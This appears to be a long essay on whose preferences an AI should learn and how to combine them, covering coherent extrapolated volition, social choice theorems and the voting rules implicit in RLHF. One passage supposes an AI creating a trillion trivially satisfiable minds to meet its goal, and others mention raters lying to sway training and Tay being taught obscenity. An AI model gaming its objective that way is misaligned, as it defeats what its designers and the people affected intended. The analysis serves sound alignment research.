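- The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to all and only those who are subject to it, for example because a law binds them.
- The *affinity principle* gives a say to all and only those who share national, social or cultural ties.

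Valentini regards the all-affected and all-subjected principles as the leading candidates. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that the all-affected principle is appealing because people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Without a say, they may be subject to forces they have little control over.

However, it is hard to know whom a decision will affect before making it. A worker with a nut allergy may have little at stake if the group is choosing between fruit and cake, but she has a great deal at stake if it can also choose a nut bar. Whether the group would choose the nut bar depends on who is in it, which is what the all-affected principle was supposed to determine. The political theorist Robert Goodin therefore argued in 2007 for including everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This would give almost everyone in the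 world a vote on almost everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts his reading as the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle can then no longer be used to draw boundaries between groups, which was its original purpose.

Existing electorates mostly follow geography instead. According to *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), this once made sense because people dealt with their neighbours more often, more deeply, more predictably and on more matters than with anyone else. In an isolated country, such as Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived, the residents were also the people affected by its decisions and bound by its laws. Today a country's trade and wars affect people far away, and its laws may reach them too. States have long claimed a right, for instance, to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency, wherever it happens. A company that offers an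 AI system worldwide has even less reason to think that only the people around its head office count.

Existing voters are not neutral about admitting others, since each new vote makes theirs less powerful. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* notes that in nineteenth-century Britain, middle-class people who had just gained the vote were in no hurry to extend it. Even when an electorate agrees to admit others, it is deciding for people who have no vote. Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

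Perhaps not everyone with something at stake needs a vote. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have votes, although some beings that aren't agents have interests. It shifts attention from who decides to what the deciders may do. A baby, for example, can have a right to safety without voting on road safety. Limiting what the deciders may do seems a promising way to protect babies and animals, but somebody still has to set the limits and decide whom they protect.

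### Why Yudkowsky starts with everyone alive

Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal to give an AI the values people would reach by idealised reflection, requires a choice of whose values to extrapolate. Yudkowsky includes every living human. He argues that the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, though he concedes that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision.

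To find a fair rule, he asks what advice he would give to programmers whose values appal him. He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists who can build a safe AI and are honest enough to worry that they might be wrong. He would want them to extrapolate everyone's preferences, not just those of people who share their faith. They would want the same from him, since they could hardly persuade him to include only Muslims. He therefore includes everyone in his own proposal.

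This is a good argument against letting any faction include only itself. It doesn't show why the list should stop at living humans, because someone who fears his own prejudices might also want to include future people or animals.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, defends the boundary mainly as a *Schelling point*, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Living people, unlike the dead, can support the project, allow it or fight over it. The dead could still be included if most people's extrapolated volitions favored it.

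Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- Including them could make a mistake permanent. If people would care about animals after reflection, their volitions will protect animals anyway.
- Extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule like gods over other animals that suffer.
- People who don't care about animals may think it unfair to give animals votes automatically. Those who do care can use their own influence to protect them.

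The article admits that the first two reasons would work just as well for programmers who wanted to extrapolate only themselves. They could argue that including everyone else might be wrong, and that everyone else might want terrible things. The case for including all humans and only humans therefore depends on the argument about fairness among people who might otherwise fight.

But Arbital also includes young children and uncontacted tribes, who, like cows, cannot withdraw their support. Its reasons are that they will live in the resulting future, that ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, that their relatives might object, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. These are good reasons, but the first two also seem to apply to many animals.

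A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that the boundary is obvious. One person might want equal weight for every living human, another for all humans who have ever lived, and a rich person might want weight to follow current influence. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural rule would give each person enough influence that she would not fight the project. Equal votes would sharply reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so the rule that best keeps the peace could be quite unfair.

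Yudkowsky would let humanity's extrapolated volition revise the procedure, including whose preferences count. The majority could extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. But if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might take the vote away from the other 20%, which he calls "a real possibility".

### Animals that count only if people care

Moret makes the strongest objection to extrapolating only human preferences in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. He imagines extrapolating only men's preferences. Women's interests would then count only as far as men cared about them after reflection. Men might turn out to care as much about women as about themselves, but women would have no good reason to rely on that. Moret argues that extrapolating only human preferences puts animals in the same position, or a worse one,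 since people tend to care less about beings less like them. He cites factory farming as evidence of how far this indifference can go.

Arbital replies that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a very capable AI could provide for them, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Suppose the caterer can buy eggs for the office cake from hens in cramped cages. Of 20 workers, 18 prefer this cake by 1 point each and don't care about the hens. If the other two object by 10 points each, the total is 18 − 20 = −2, and the caterer doesn't buy the eggs. If they object by only 5 points each, the total is 18 − 10 = 8, and the caterer buys them.

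Neither sum includes the hens' suffering, so both results would stay the same if it doubled without the two objectors noticing. Arbital may well be right that animals would usually do well under the proposal, but that would depend on enough people caring about them.

Moret therefore proposes extrapolating the preferences of every being that has at least a non-negligible chance of being *sentient*, or able to have good and bad experiences. He claims that there are very strong moral reasons to do this, not that it is the best policy all things considered, since other reasons could outweigh them. The term "non-negligible" is vague. If one chance in a thousand is enough, the extrapolation may include a huge number of insects, and someone has to decide whether each insect's preferences get full weight or a thousandth of it.

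Digital minds raise the same problem in a form that people could exploit. Suppose an AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted. It could create a trillion simple minds that wanted only to see the number 7, show it to them, and ignore everyone else. Moret prevents this by having the AI act at each moment on the volitions of those who already exist. New minds' volitions count only once those minds exist, so the AI can't use them to justify creating the minds.

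This removes the AI's incentive to create minds that are easy to please, but people could still want to create minds that would vote with them. Moret expects extrapolated people to know better than to do this. That is quite optimistic, since someone who knows exactly how the votes work is also well placed to manipulate them. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could try to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide. Any rule about standing therefore needs some protection against people who would try to change the electorate instead of persuading it.

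### Speaking for those who cannot answer

A designer who wants to include hens still has to find out what they want. Baum points out that cows and frogs can't answer a questionnaire, though researchers can watch their behaviour and scan their brains. Interpreting this evidence requires assumptions about how an animal's goals lead to its actions, just as interpreting the woman's snack orders did, and nobody can check these assumptions by asking the animal. Future people provide no direct evidence because they don't exist yet.

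The usual solution is a *proxy*, someone who tries to express the views an absent being would have. Shareholders who can't attend a meeting appoint proxies, and there are proposals to give future generations representatives in today's parliaments. But the choice of proxy can decide the result. A farmer, a vet and an animal rights campaigner could all speak for hens and ask for very different things. One way to limit this is to let proxies speak only for interests that the evidence clearly supports. For example, a vet can show that a cage causes a hen pain much more convincingly than she can show which economic policies the hen would prefer.

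A proxy sometimes needs standards from outside the being she represents, as the case of infants shows. Yudkowsky doubts that extrapolating a six-month-old's own wishes would produce an ordinary adult. The expectation that babies will grow into adults comes from their genes and their parents, not from anything a baby wants. He fears that an AI following only a baby's extrapolated wishes might turn the baby into a strange kind of super-infant. Most parents would be horrified, but he leaves open whether a wiser civilisation would agree with them.

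Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without a list of beings altogether. He treats every physical structure as a possible holder of preferences and uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to estimate what its utility function u would be:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) · P(u) / P(structure)

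P(u) is how plausible the goal u is in itself, and is higher for simpler goals. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. The structure's welfare is the sum, over all possible functions u, of u's value for the whole history of the world multiplied by that function's probability. The final goal is the total welfare of all structures that ever exist.

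A rock should get high probabilities only for utility functions that give every outcome the same value, so it won't affect any decision. If a thermostat had a 10% probability of wanting the room at 20°C and a 90% probability of being indifferent, that goal would count a tenth as much as it would if the thermostat certainly had it. How much something's preferences count is then a matter of degree, and nobody has to decide in advance whether to include hens.

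But Oesterheld acknowledges that the probabilities are ultimately subjective, and assuming rough rationality brings back the problem of telling goals from mistakes. His formula also replaces the list of beings that count with a view about why beings matter. It gives weight to whatever seems to have goals, while Moret gives weight to whatever might be able to suffer, so a thermostat has some standing under Oesterheld's formula but probably none under Moret's view.

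### Leaving out preferences instead of people

Excluding people for having bad values is dangerous, partly because somebody has to decide which values are bad. Baum notes that ideas about madness have changed dramatically over time, so today's definition of an antisocial person may also be wrong. A more limited approach is to keep everyone in the electorate but ignore some of their preferences. For example, a sadist could still help choose an office snack, but his wish to see a colleague go hungry wouldn't count.

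Harsanyi wanted to base public decisions on people's informed preferences, but he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that we should satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping him hurt another. He still counted a hostile person as a member of the moral community and excluded only the hostile part of his personality.

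Arbital reports an example by Thomas Cederborg that shows how much damage a few malicious people could do without such a filter. Suppose people negotiate over the future, and if the talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. One person in a hundred sincerely wants to create a hell for everyone else. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the others and hell is worth −100, then even if they all agree on what heaven is like, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to each of them. They would do better to accept a future worth 0, so the malicious 1% could demand almost everything. The article treats this as a decisive reason not to start negotiations from that lottery. It is also a reason to keep malicious preferences out of the bargaining.

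In his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences", Goodin distinguished filters on outputs from filters on inputs. A constitution filters outputs when it forbids a law that the majority wants. *Laundering* filters inputs by ignoring certain preferences before anyone adds them up. He argued that this can respect people, since they often have preferences they would rather not have. That argument applies to Fred, who hopes to stop hating, but not to someone content with his hatred.

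Armstrong considers two filters in *Combining individual preference utility functions*. The first removes every preference about other people's behaviour or experiences. This would stop a majority from imposing its religion, but it would also remove the wish that others should have basic human rights. The second removes only preferences for harming others. It would still allow a wish for punishment that deters crime or satisfies a victim, but not for punishment as abstract justice. Armstrong thinks most people might agree to this, because they tend to care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's.

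One reason for the broader filter comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that counting people's *external* preferences, those about what others should have, can amount to counting some people twice. If five colleagues have chosen their own snacks but also want the woman to eat fruit, adding up all the preferences lets them outvote her on her own snack. But the two workers' objection to the caged hens is also an external preference. If designers exclude animals from the electorate and then remove all external preferences, they remove the only protection that Arbital offers animals. So designers can't safely choose a filter without considering who has standing.

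Preferences formed under deprivation are even harder to assess. Amartya Sen and Jon Elster drew attention to people who learn to want only what they can get. An agency worker who has never had a lunch break may honestly say that she doesn't want one. Taking her answer at face value would let her employer benefit from having lowered her expectations. Ignoring it would mean telling her what she really wants, as preference purification does. It seems better to offer her breaks for a month and ask again, as long as she can still refuse them. Even then, a different answer may reflect a new preference instead of one she already had.

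Yudkowsky originally opposed such filters because someone who extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred has already decided that compassion is good and hatred isn't. He preferred to take that judgement from people's own wish to be better. He also thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

The later Arbital article nevertheless includes a filter, in case most people turn out to be selfish even after reflection. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition, then checks whether the project's contributors would accept the result under their own extrapolated volition. If they would not, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. The AI repeats the check on this version and shuts down if the contributors would reject it too. The article's defence is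 that people who think it is fine to disregard others have no grounds to complain when others disregard them.

That is probably the easiest filter to defend, because it holds people to their own standard. But it favours a particular idea of fairness, and it gives a veto to the people who built the AI, weighted by how much each contributed. The veto is a good safeguard against disaster, though it gives them more power than Yudkowsky originally thought programmers deserved. The other filters also favour particular ideas of fairness. Harsanyi excludes resentment, for example, but a badly paid cleaner's resentment of her employer may be a reasonable response to injustice. Filtering out cruelty still seems far better than counting it, provided designers admit they are making a moral judgement.

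### Whose preferences AI systems learn from today

Companies that train AI systems already count some people's preferences. They show *raters* two or more answers to the same request, ask which is better, and use the results to fit a reward function. For InstructGPT, an early model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters (Ouyang et al., 2022). Among those who answered a survey, the largest groups were from the Philippines and Bangladesh, followed by Americans. The raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had chosen at random between two answers. They also followed OpenAI's written instructions, so their choices partly expressed the company's preferences.

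Companies rarely publish such details about their newest models, but researchers have begun collecting broader data. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries and releases almost 200,000 comparisons by raters from those countries. This is much broader than a sample of 40 contractors, though it still leaves out most countries. Public consultations can reach other people, but their participants are not necessarily typical either.

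A system can also learn from whoever uses it most. Microsoft let its chatbot Tay learn from Twitter users, which in effect gave the most standing to the people who sent the most messages. Baum recalls that a vocal minority taught Tay to be obscene, although many people didn't want that.

A more varied group of raters also needs more varied answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models, so raters often had to choose between answers that reflected similar values. Such choices reveal little about preferences that none of the answers reflect.

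## Combining many people's preferences into one function

Once the office decides who has a say in the snack order, someone has to combine those people's preferences. Combining them would be a problem even if every worker had a consistent utility function that she accepted.

### Why rankings are not enough

The caterer could start by asking each worker only for a ranking. Suppose Ann ranks apples first, biscuits second and cake third. Ben's order is biscuits, cake, apples, and Carla's is cake, apples, biscuits. Two of the three prefer apples to biscuits, two prefer biscuits to cake, and two prefer cake to apples, so the majority's preferences go in a circle even though no individual's do.

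The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the study of collective choice to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, the options in his framework can be candidates in an election or whole states of a society. He wanted a rule that turns any combination of individual rankings into one complete and transitive ranking, and that meets three conditions:

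- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how society ranks X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of other options.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no such rule exists if there are at least three options and a finite number of people.

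Rankings omit how strongly people feel. If Carla has a bad reaction to biscuits and Ann and Ben hardly care what they eat, the caterer should probably avoid biscuits, but a rule that receives only rankings can't take this into account. Arrow left this information out deliberately, because he thought comparing different people's utilities had no meaning.

If we can compare utilities between people, we can add everyone's utilities and rank the options by their totals. The ranking is always complete and transitive. If everyone prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y. No one is a dictator, and the ranking of X and Y depends only on people's utilities for X and Y. Arrow's theorem still holds, because his framework excludes the comparisons between people that this method uses.

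Adding utilities requires us to compare gains and losses, such as whether Carla would gain more from apples than Ben would lose, but not to know which of them is better off overall. A rule that always helps the worst-off person requires us to know who that is, but not to compare the sizes of gains. People often make both kinds of comparison, for example when they give up a seat to someone on crutches, so these comparisons seem much more likely to be imprecise than meaningless.

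### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that Mill, Sidgwick and Richard Hare argued for utilitarianism but took for granted that people's utilities should be added up. By the 1950s, many economists had given up this assumption. Harsanyi begins *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by granting that the simple idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities had failed to withstand criticism from Pareto's followers. The economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with whatever function best expressed a person's own value judgements.

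Harsanyi then gave a new argument for adding, which doesn't require anyone to measure pleasure. He assumed that:

- each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern;
- society's preferences over lotteries satisfy them too;
- whenever every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent as well.

He proved that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

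W(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + w₂·u₂(x) + … + wₙ·uₙ(x) + constant

A simple case shows roughly why. Suppose one outcome gives Dora a utility of 1 and Emil 0, another gives Dora 0 and Emil 1, and a third gives each of them 0.5. A coin toss between the first two outcomes also gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. Both are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and the third outcome, so society must be too. Society values the coin toss at the average of its values for the first two outcomes, so it must value the third outcome at that same average. The same reasoning applies at any odds, and only a weighted sum of their utilities fits all these averages.

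The theorem allows zero or even negative weights. To make all the weights positive, we can also assume that society prefers one option to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects.

The assumption about society's preferences is the most open to challenge. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected that it makes society indifferent to fairness. Suppose Dora and Emil both want the last slice of cake, and either outcome is equally good for society. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, giving the slice to Dora is then as good as tossing a coin for it, although many people think the coin would be fairer. One could answer by including a fair chance in the description of the outcome, as Broome did with context for preferences that depend on it. That saves the theorem, but people's utility functions then have to cover how the food is allocated as well as what they eat.

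The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Any positive weights satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, even ones that count Dora a thousand times as much as Emil. Giving everyone a weight of 1 doesn't solve this, because a utility function's unit is a free choice. We could multiply all of Dora's utilities by ten, and she would then have ten times as much influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as the reason to consider only weighted sums for AI systems, but somebody still has to choose the weights in its formulas.

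In the 1970s Amartya Sen raised a further objection, that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure welfare. Their averages match a person's preferences over lotteries, but someone who dislikes risk may not rank lotteries by average welfare. Suppose we could measure welfare from 0 to 100, and Dora's and Emil's utilities were each the square root of their own welfare. Dora would be indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, because both have an expected utility of 5. Giving both people 25 would produce the same total utility, 10, as giving one of them 100 and the other 0, but total welfare would be 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. So a society that maximises the sum of utilities may not maximise total welfare.

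Harsanyi's defenders can reply that we have no independent way to measure welfare, and that the risks Dora would take are our best evidence of how much she has at stake. People who only want to build a function from people's preferences don't need to settle this dispute. But if Sen is right, they can't justify their weights by saying that equal amounts of welfare count equally, because their numbers don't measure welfare.

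### Choosing a common scale

Suppose the caterer offers four weekly menus, A, B, C and D. Dora's utilities for them are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and Emil's are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Dora cares almost only about getting A, while Emil is equally happy with B or C. The caterer has to normalise these numbers before adding them.

It seems fair to scale everyone's utilities so that the distance between best and worst is the same for each person. Dora's and Emil's utilities both already have a range of 1, so the totals are 1 for A and 1.1 for B, and B wins. It seems just as fair to give everyone's utilities the same standard deviation, which measures how far the numbers typically are from their average. Teachers sometimes do this with marks from different exams. The standard deviation is about 0.42 for Dora and 0.5 for Emil. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives totals of about 2.38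 for A and 2.24 for B, so A wins.

A commenter on *Combining individual preference utility functions* suggests dividing each person's utilities by what that person would expect to lose if a randomly chosen person picked the outcome. Dora has an even chance of getting A or Emil's choice. If Emil breaks his tie in her favour by choosing B, her expected utility is 0.55, so her loss is 0.45. Emil's loss is 0.5. After the division, A and B tie, as two people's favourites always do under this rule.

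The table adds two other scales, including the mean-max normalisation that Armstrong used within a single person. Totals can be compared only within a row.

| How the caterer sets the scale | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distance from worst to best | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | B |
| Equal standard deviation | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.00 | A |
| Best menu 1, average menu 0 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 | B |
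| Each person's utilities add up to 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.50 | A |
| Equal expected loss from a random chooser | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.00 | Tie |

All five scales represent Dora's and Emil's preferences perfectly. A wins whenever one unit of Dora's original utility counts for more than about 1.11 units of Emil's. Their preferences don't determine how much her units should count relative to his, so the caterer has to choose that ratio on other grounds.

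With some scales, removing one option can also change how the others rank, which is the problem that adding utilities was supposed to avoid. Suppose the caterer stops offering menu D, which nobody wants. The standard deviations change to about 0.45 and 0.47, and the totals become 2.22 for A and 2.34 for B, so B now beats A. A had won only because D was on the list, which violates Arrow's independence condition. Comparing utilities therefore avoids his theorem only if the scale doesn't depend on which options are available.

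We could try to find a unit in people's experience. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparisons between people using Francis Edgeworth's *just perceivable increment* of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If each increment counts equally for everyone, we could in principle count how many separate the worst menu from the best for each person. This would turn part of the choice of scale into a question of fact, but counting the increments equally is still a moral decision. If Dora can notice twenty increments between the worst menu and the best, and Emil only five, her snacks would matter four times as much as his. The unit also measures only happiness, so it wouldn't help with preferences about anything else.

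Multiplying utilities instead of adding them, a rule known as *Nash welfare*, makes the ranking of options independent of each person's units. If we multiply all of Dora's utilities by ten, every product is multiplied by ten and the ranking stays the same. The rule also favours equality. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3. However, the ranking depends on where each person's zero is, so the caterer has to decide what counts as getting nothing. With Dora's and Emil's utilities as they stand, B has the only product above zero and wins. If we add 10 to all of Emil's utilities, A wins because its product is 10 and B's is 1.1.

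### Training on pooled ratings is already a vote

Companies that train AI systems on human ratings combine people's preferences too, even if nobody at the company has chosen a rule for doing so. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that many machine learning systems already carry out social choice without anyone examining the values involved.

A common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The company pools the raters' comparisons without recording who made them, then fits one reward function to the pooled data using the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1. This model, known as Bradley–Terry, treats the raters as one person who sometimes makes mistakes.

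Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and no one makes a mistake. A beats B by 60 to 40 and C by the same margin, so its average win rate is 0.6. B wins 40% of the time against A and always beats C, so its average win rate is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, while C's is 0.2.

If raters compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives C a reward of 0, A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The reward function therefore ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B.

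Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when pooled comparisons come from people who differ in ways the data don't record, the fitted rewards always rank answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. If the model predicts a lower average win rate for an answer than the raters gave it, raising that answer's reward improves the fit. At the best fit, the predicted and actual average win rates are therefore equal for every answer. Since an answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, the rewards rank answers by their actual averages too. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

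The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can give any answer any score. Under those assumptions, it identifies the exact voting rule, which has known faults.

Without C, A would win by 60 to 40, so the Borda count violates independence as well. Near-copies can also change the result. Suppose the company's model produces four slightly different wordings of A, and raters split evenly between them. Each wording has an average win rate of 0.54 and B has 0.52, so one of the wordings of A wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that this problem arises naturally for language models, which often paraphrase the same answer many times. They describe a fix by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though somebody has to define how similar two answers are.

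Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% who prefer A pretend to rank B last, B's average falls to 0.4 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that anyone who rates answers for a system trained this way has a similar incentive to lie.

Routine data cleaning, meant only to remove noise, can change the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the rewards. The fitted rewards then rank answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is *Copeland's rule*. In the example, A wins two contests and B one, so A comes first, which it would not have done without the cleaning.

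B could still be the right choice, though. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. If the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0, then B's average utility is 0.94 and A's is 0.6. But if the majority values B at only 0.1, B's average falls to 0.46, below A's. People would make the same comparisons in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons like these, however many there are.

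They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. Suppose mentioning the grant loses 80% of users 1 unit of utility each and gains the other 20% 20 units each. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favor the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

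### When averaging makes sense

The best defence of pooled training is that many questions have right answers. If raters are checking which of two summaries gets a date wrong, their disagreements are mostly mistakes rather than minority values that deserve representation, and averaging helps remove them. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, their majority answer is right about 90% of the time.

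In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) connect the standard method to a long line of work that assumes people give noisy estimates of a common truth. They argue that this assumption fails for AI alignment, where people can legitimately disagree because they have different values or priorities.

Pooled training can work even when people disagree about value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. These conditions are plausible for small differences in taste, but they fail for the Pell Grant answer, the only one on which a few people have much more at stake than everyone else.

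Most real questions mix facts and values. Two raters may disagree about a medical answer because one misread it, or because one cares more about frankness and the other about kindness. Asking the same people again would help separate these cases. A rater who changes her answer on a second reading probably made a mistake, while one who gives the same answer each time and can explain it probably holds that preference. A company that pools anonymous comparisons can't tell these raters apart.

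### Overruling everyone and losing welfare

Real reward functions can't store a separate score for every answer, so they compute scores from an answer's features, which lets them score new answers too. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, and prove that the usual ways of fitting it can violate two basic conditions. The first is unanimity, or *Pareto optimality*, which requires the learned ranking to put one answer above another if everyone prefers it. The second is *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the learned ranking to match the majority's preference on every pair whenever some reward function of this form can do so.

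It is surprising that a method can learn that everyone prefers one answer and still score it lower. We can adapt an example from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, to show how this happens with a single rater. She gives taste a weight of 0.5 and health a weight of 1:

| Snack | Taste | Health | Her score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
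| Cake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | About 1 |
| Fruit | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | About −0.09 |
| Biscuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the squares of the learned weights must add up to 1, so that more weight on health means less on taste. Two of her three comparisons involve cake, which differs greatly from the other snacks, mainly in taste. The best fit gives taste almost all the weight and health only about 0.06. It gets both cake comparisons right but ranks the biscuit above the fruit, even though she is the only person it learned from and she prefers the fruit. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement among several raters can limit the weights in much the same way, even if the designers set no limit.

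A more flexible reward function doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. They also find that weighted sums satisfy unanimity in an ideal case, when the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences between answers are all the same size. This suggests that choosing the comparisons more carefully would help. Ge and colleagues design a different voting rule that satisfies both conditions, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a trainable method that violates them less often than the standard method.

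These theorems show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do. Large groups of raters rarely agree completely, and companies usually adjust the features during training, whereas the simplest theorem assumes they are fixed. Still, Halpern and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't respect unanimity fails a very basic requirement, since every standard voting rule meets it.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much welfare a method can lose. It defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any system could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve only half of that. The paper assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that her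 choices follow the noisy-rationality formula.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β = 5, the limit is about 2.5. In one case close to this limit, about 9% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 91% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no method can identify the special answer, even though its average utility is about two and a half times that of any other.

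The limit gets worse as β rises, so more reliable raters can reveal less about how strongly they feel. Raters who make random mistakes make fewer when they care a lot, so their error rate shows the strength of their preferences. But raters who almost never make mistakes give the same answer whether they care a lot or a little.

Without a limit on how far training may change the system, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of that number, or about 6.4 when β = 5. But companies usually penalise a system for moving far from its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. This can happen when the reward function scores the most frequently compared answers accurately and the others inaccurately, and the penalty forces the system to choose among the others.

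These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real systems lose this much. The results also assume that everyone's utilities are on a common scale, since average utility has no meaning until we decide how to compare one person's utilities with another's. Gölz and colleagues note that their assumption is weaker than the usual ones, such as requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1.

Companies could also ask each person for two comparisons instead of one, which seems worth the small extra effort. Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how common each type of preference is, as long as the company records which answers came from the same person.

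### Keeping the disagreement visible

Some newer methods don't reduce everyone's preferences to one score. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a system so that, on average, no alternative beats it in direct comparisons. Without a penalty for changing the system, the result is a *maximal lottery*, a random choice with the same property. For Ann, Ben and Carla, whose majority preferences go in a circle, it would pick each snack a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with or without the penalty, Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee in their setting.

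However, a maximal lottery shows disagreement only when no option beats all the others. If 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the lottery always picks A, the answer the 40% like least.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead learn a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wider when people disagree about the answer. They tested this on ratings in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward function trained on both sets scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When they judged each answer by the low end of its range, the figure fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This caution worked well because the disagreement was a sign of danger. In the Pell Grant example, the same caution might remove the answer that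 poor students need, because people disagree about that answer too.

A system could also learn several reward functions. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of functions that together reproduce how often people prefer each answer. In the 60–40 example, one function would rank A first, with a 60% share, and another would rank B first, with a 40% share. The system could then show a user both answers, ask which view is closer to hers, or give each answer in proportion to its share. A system that goes further and adapts to each user may reinforce the views she already holds.

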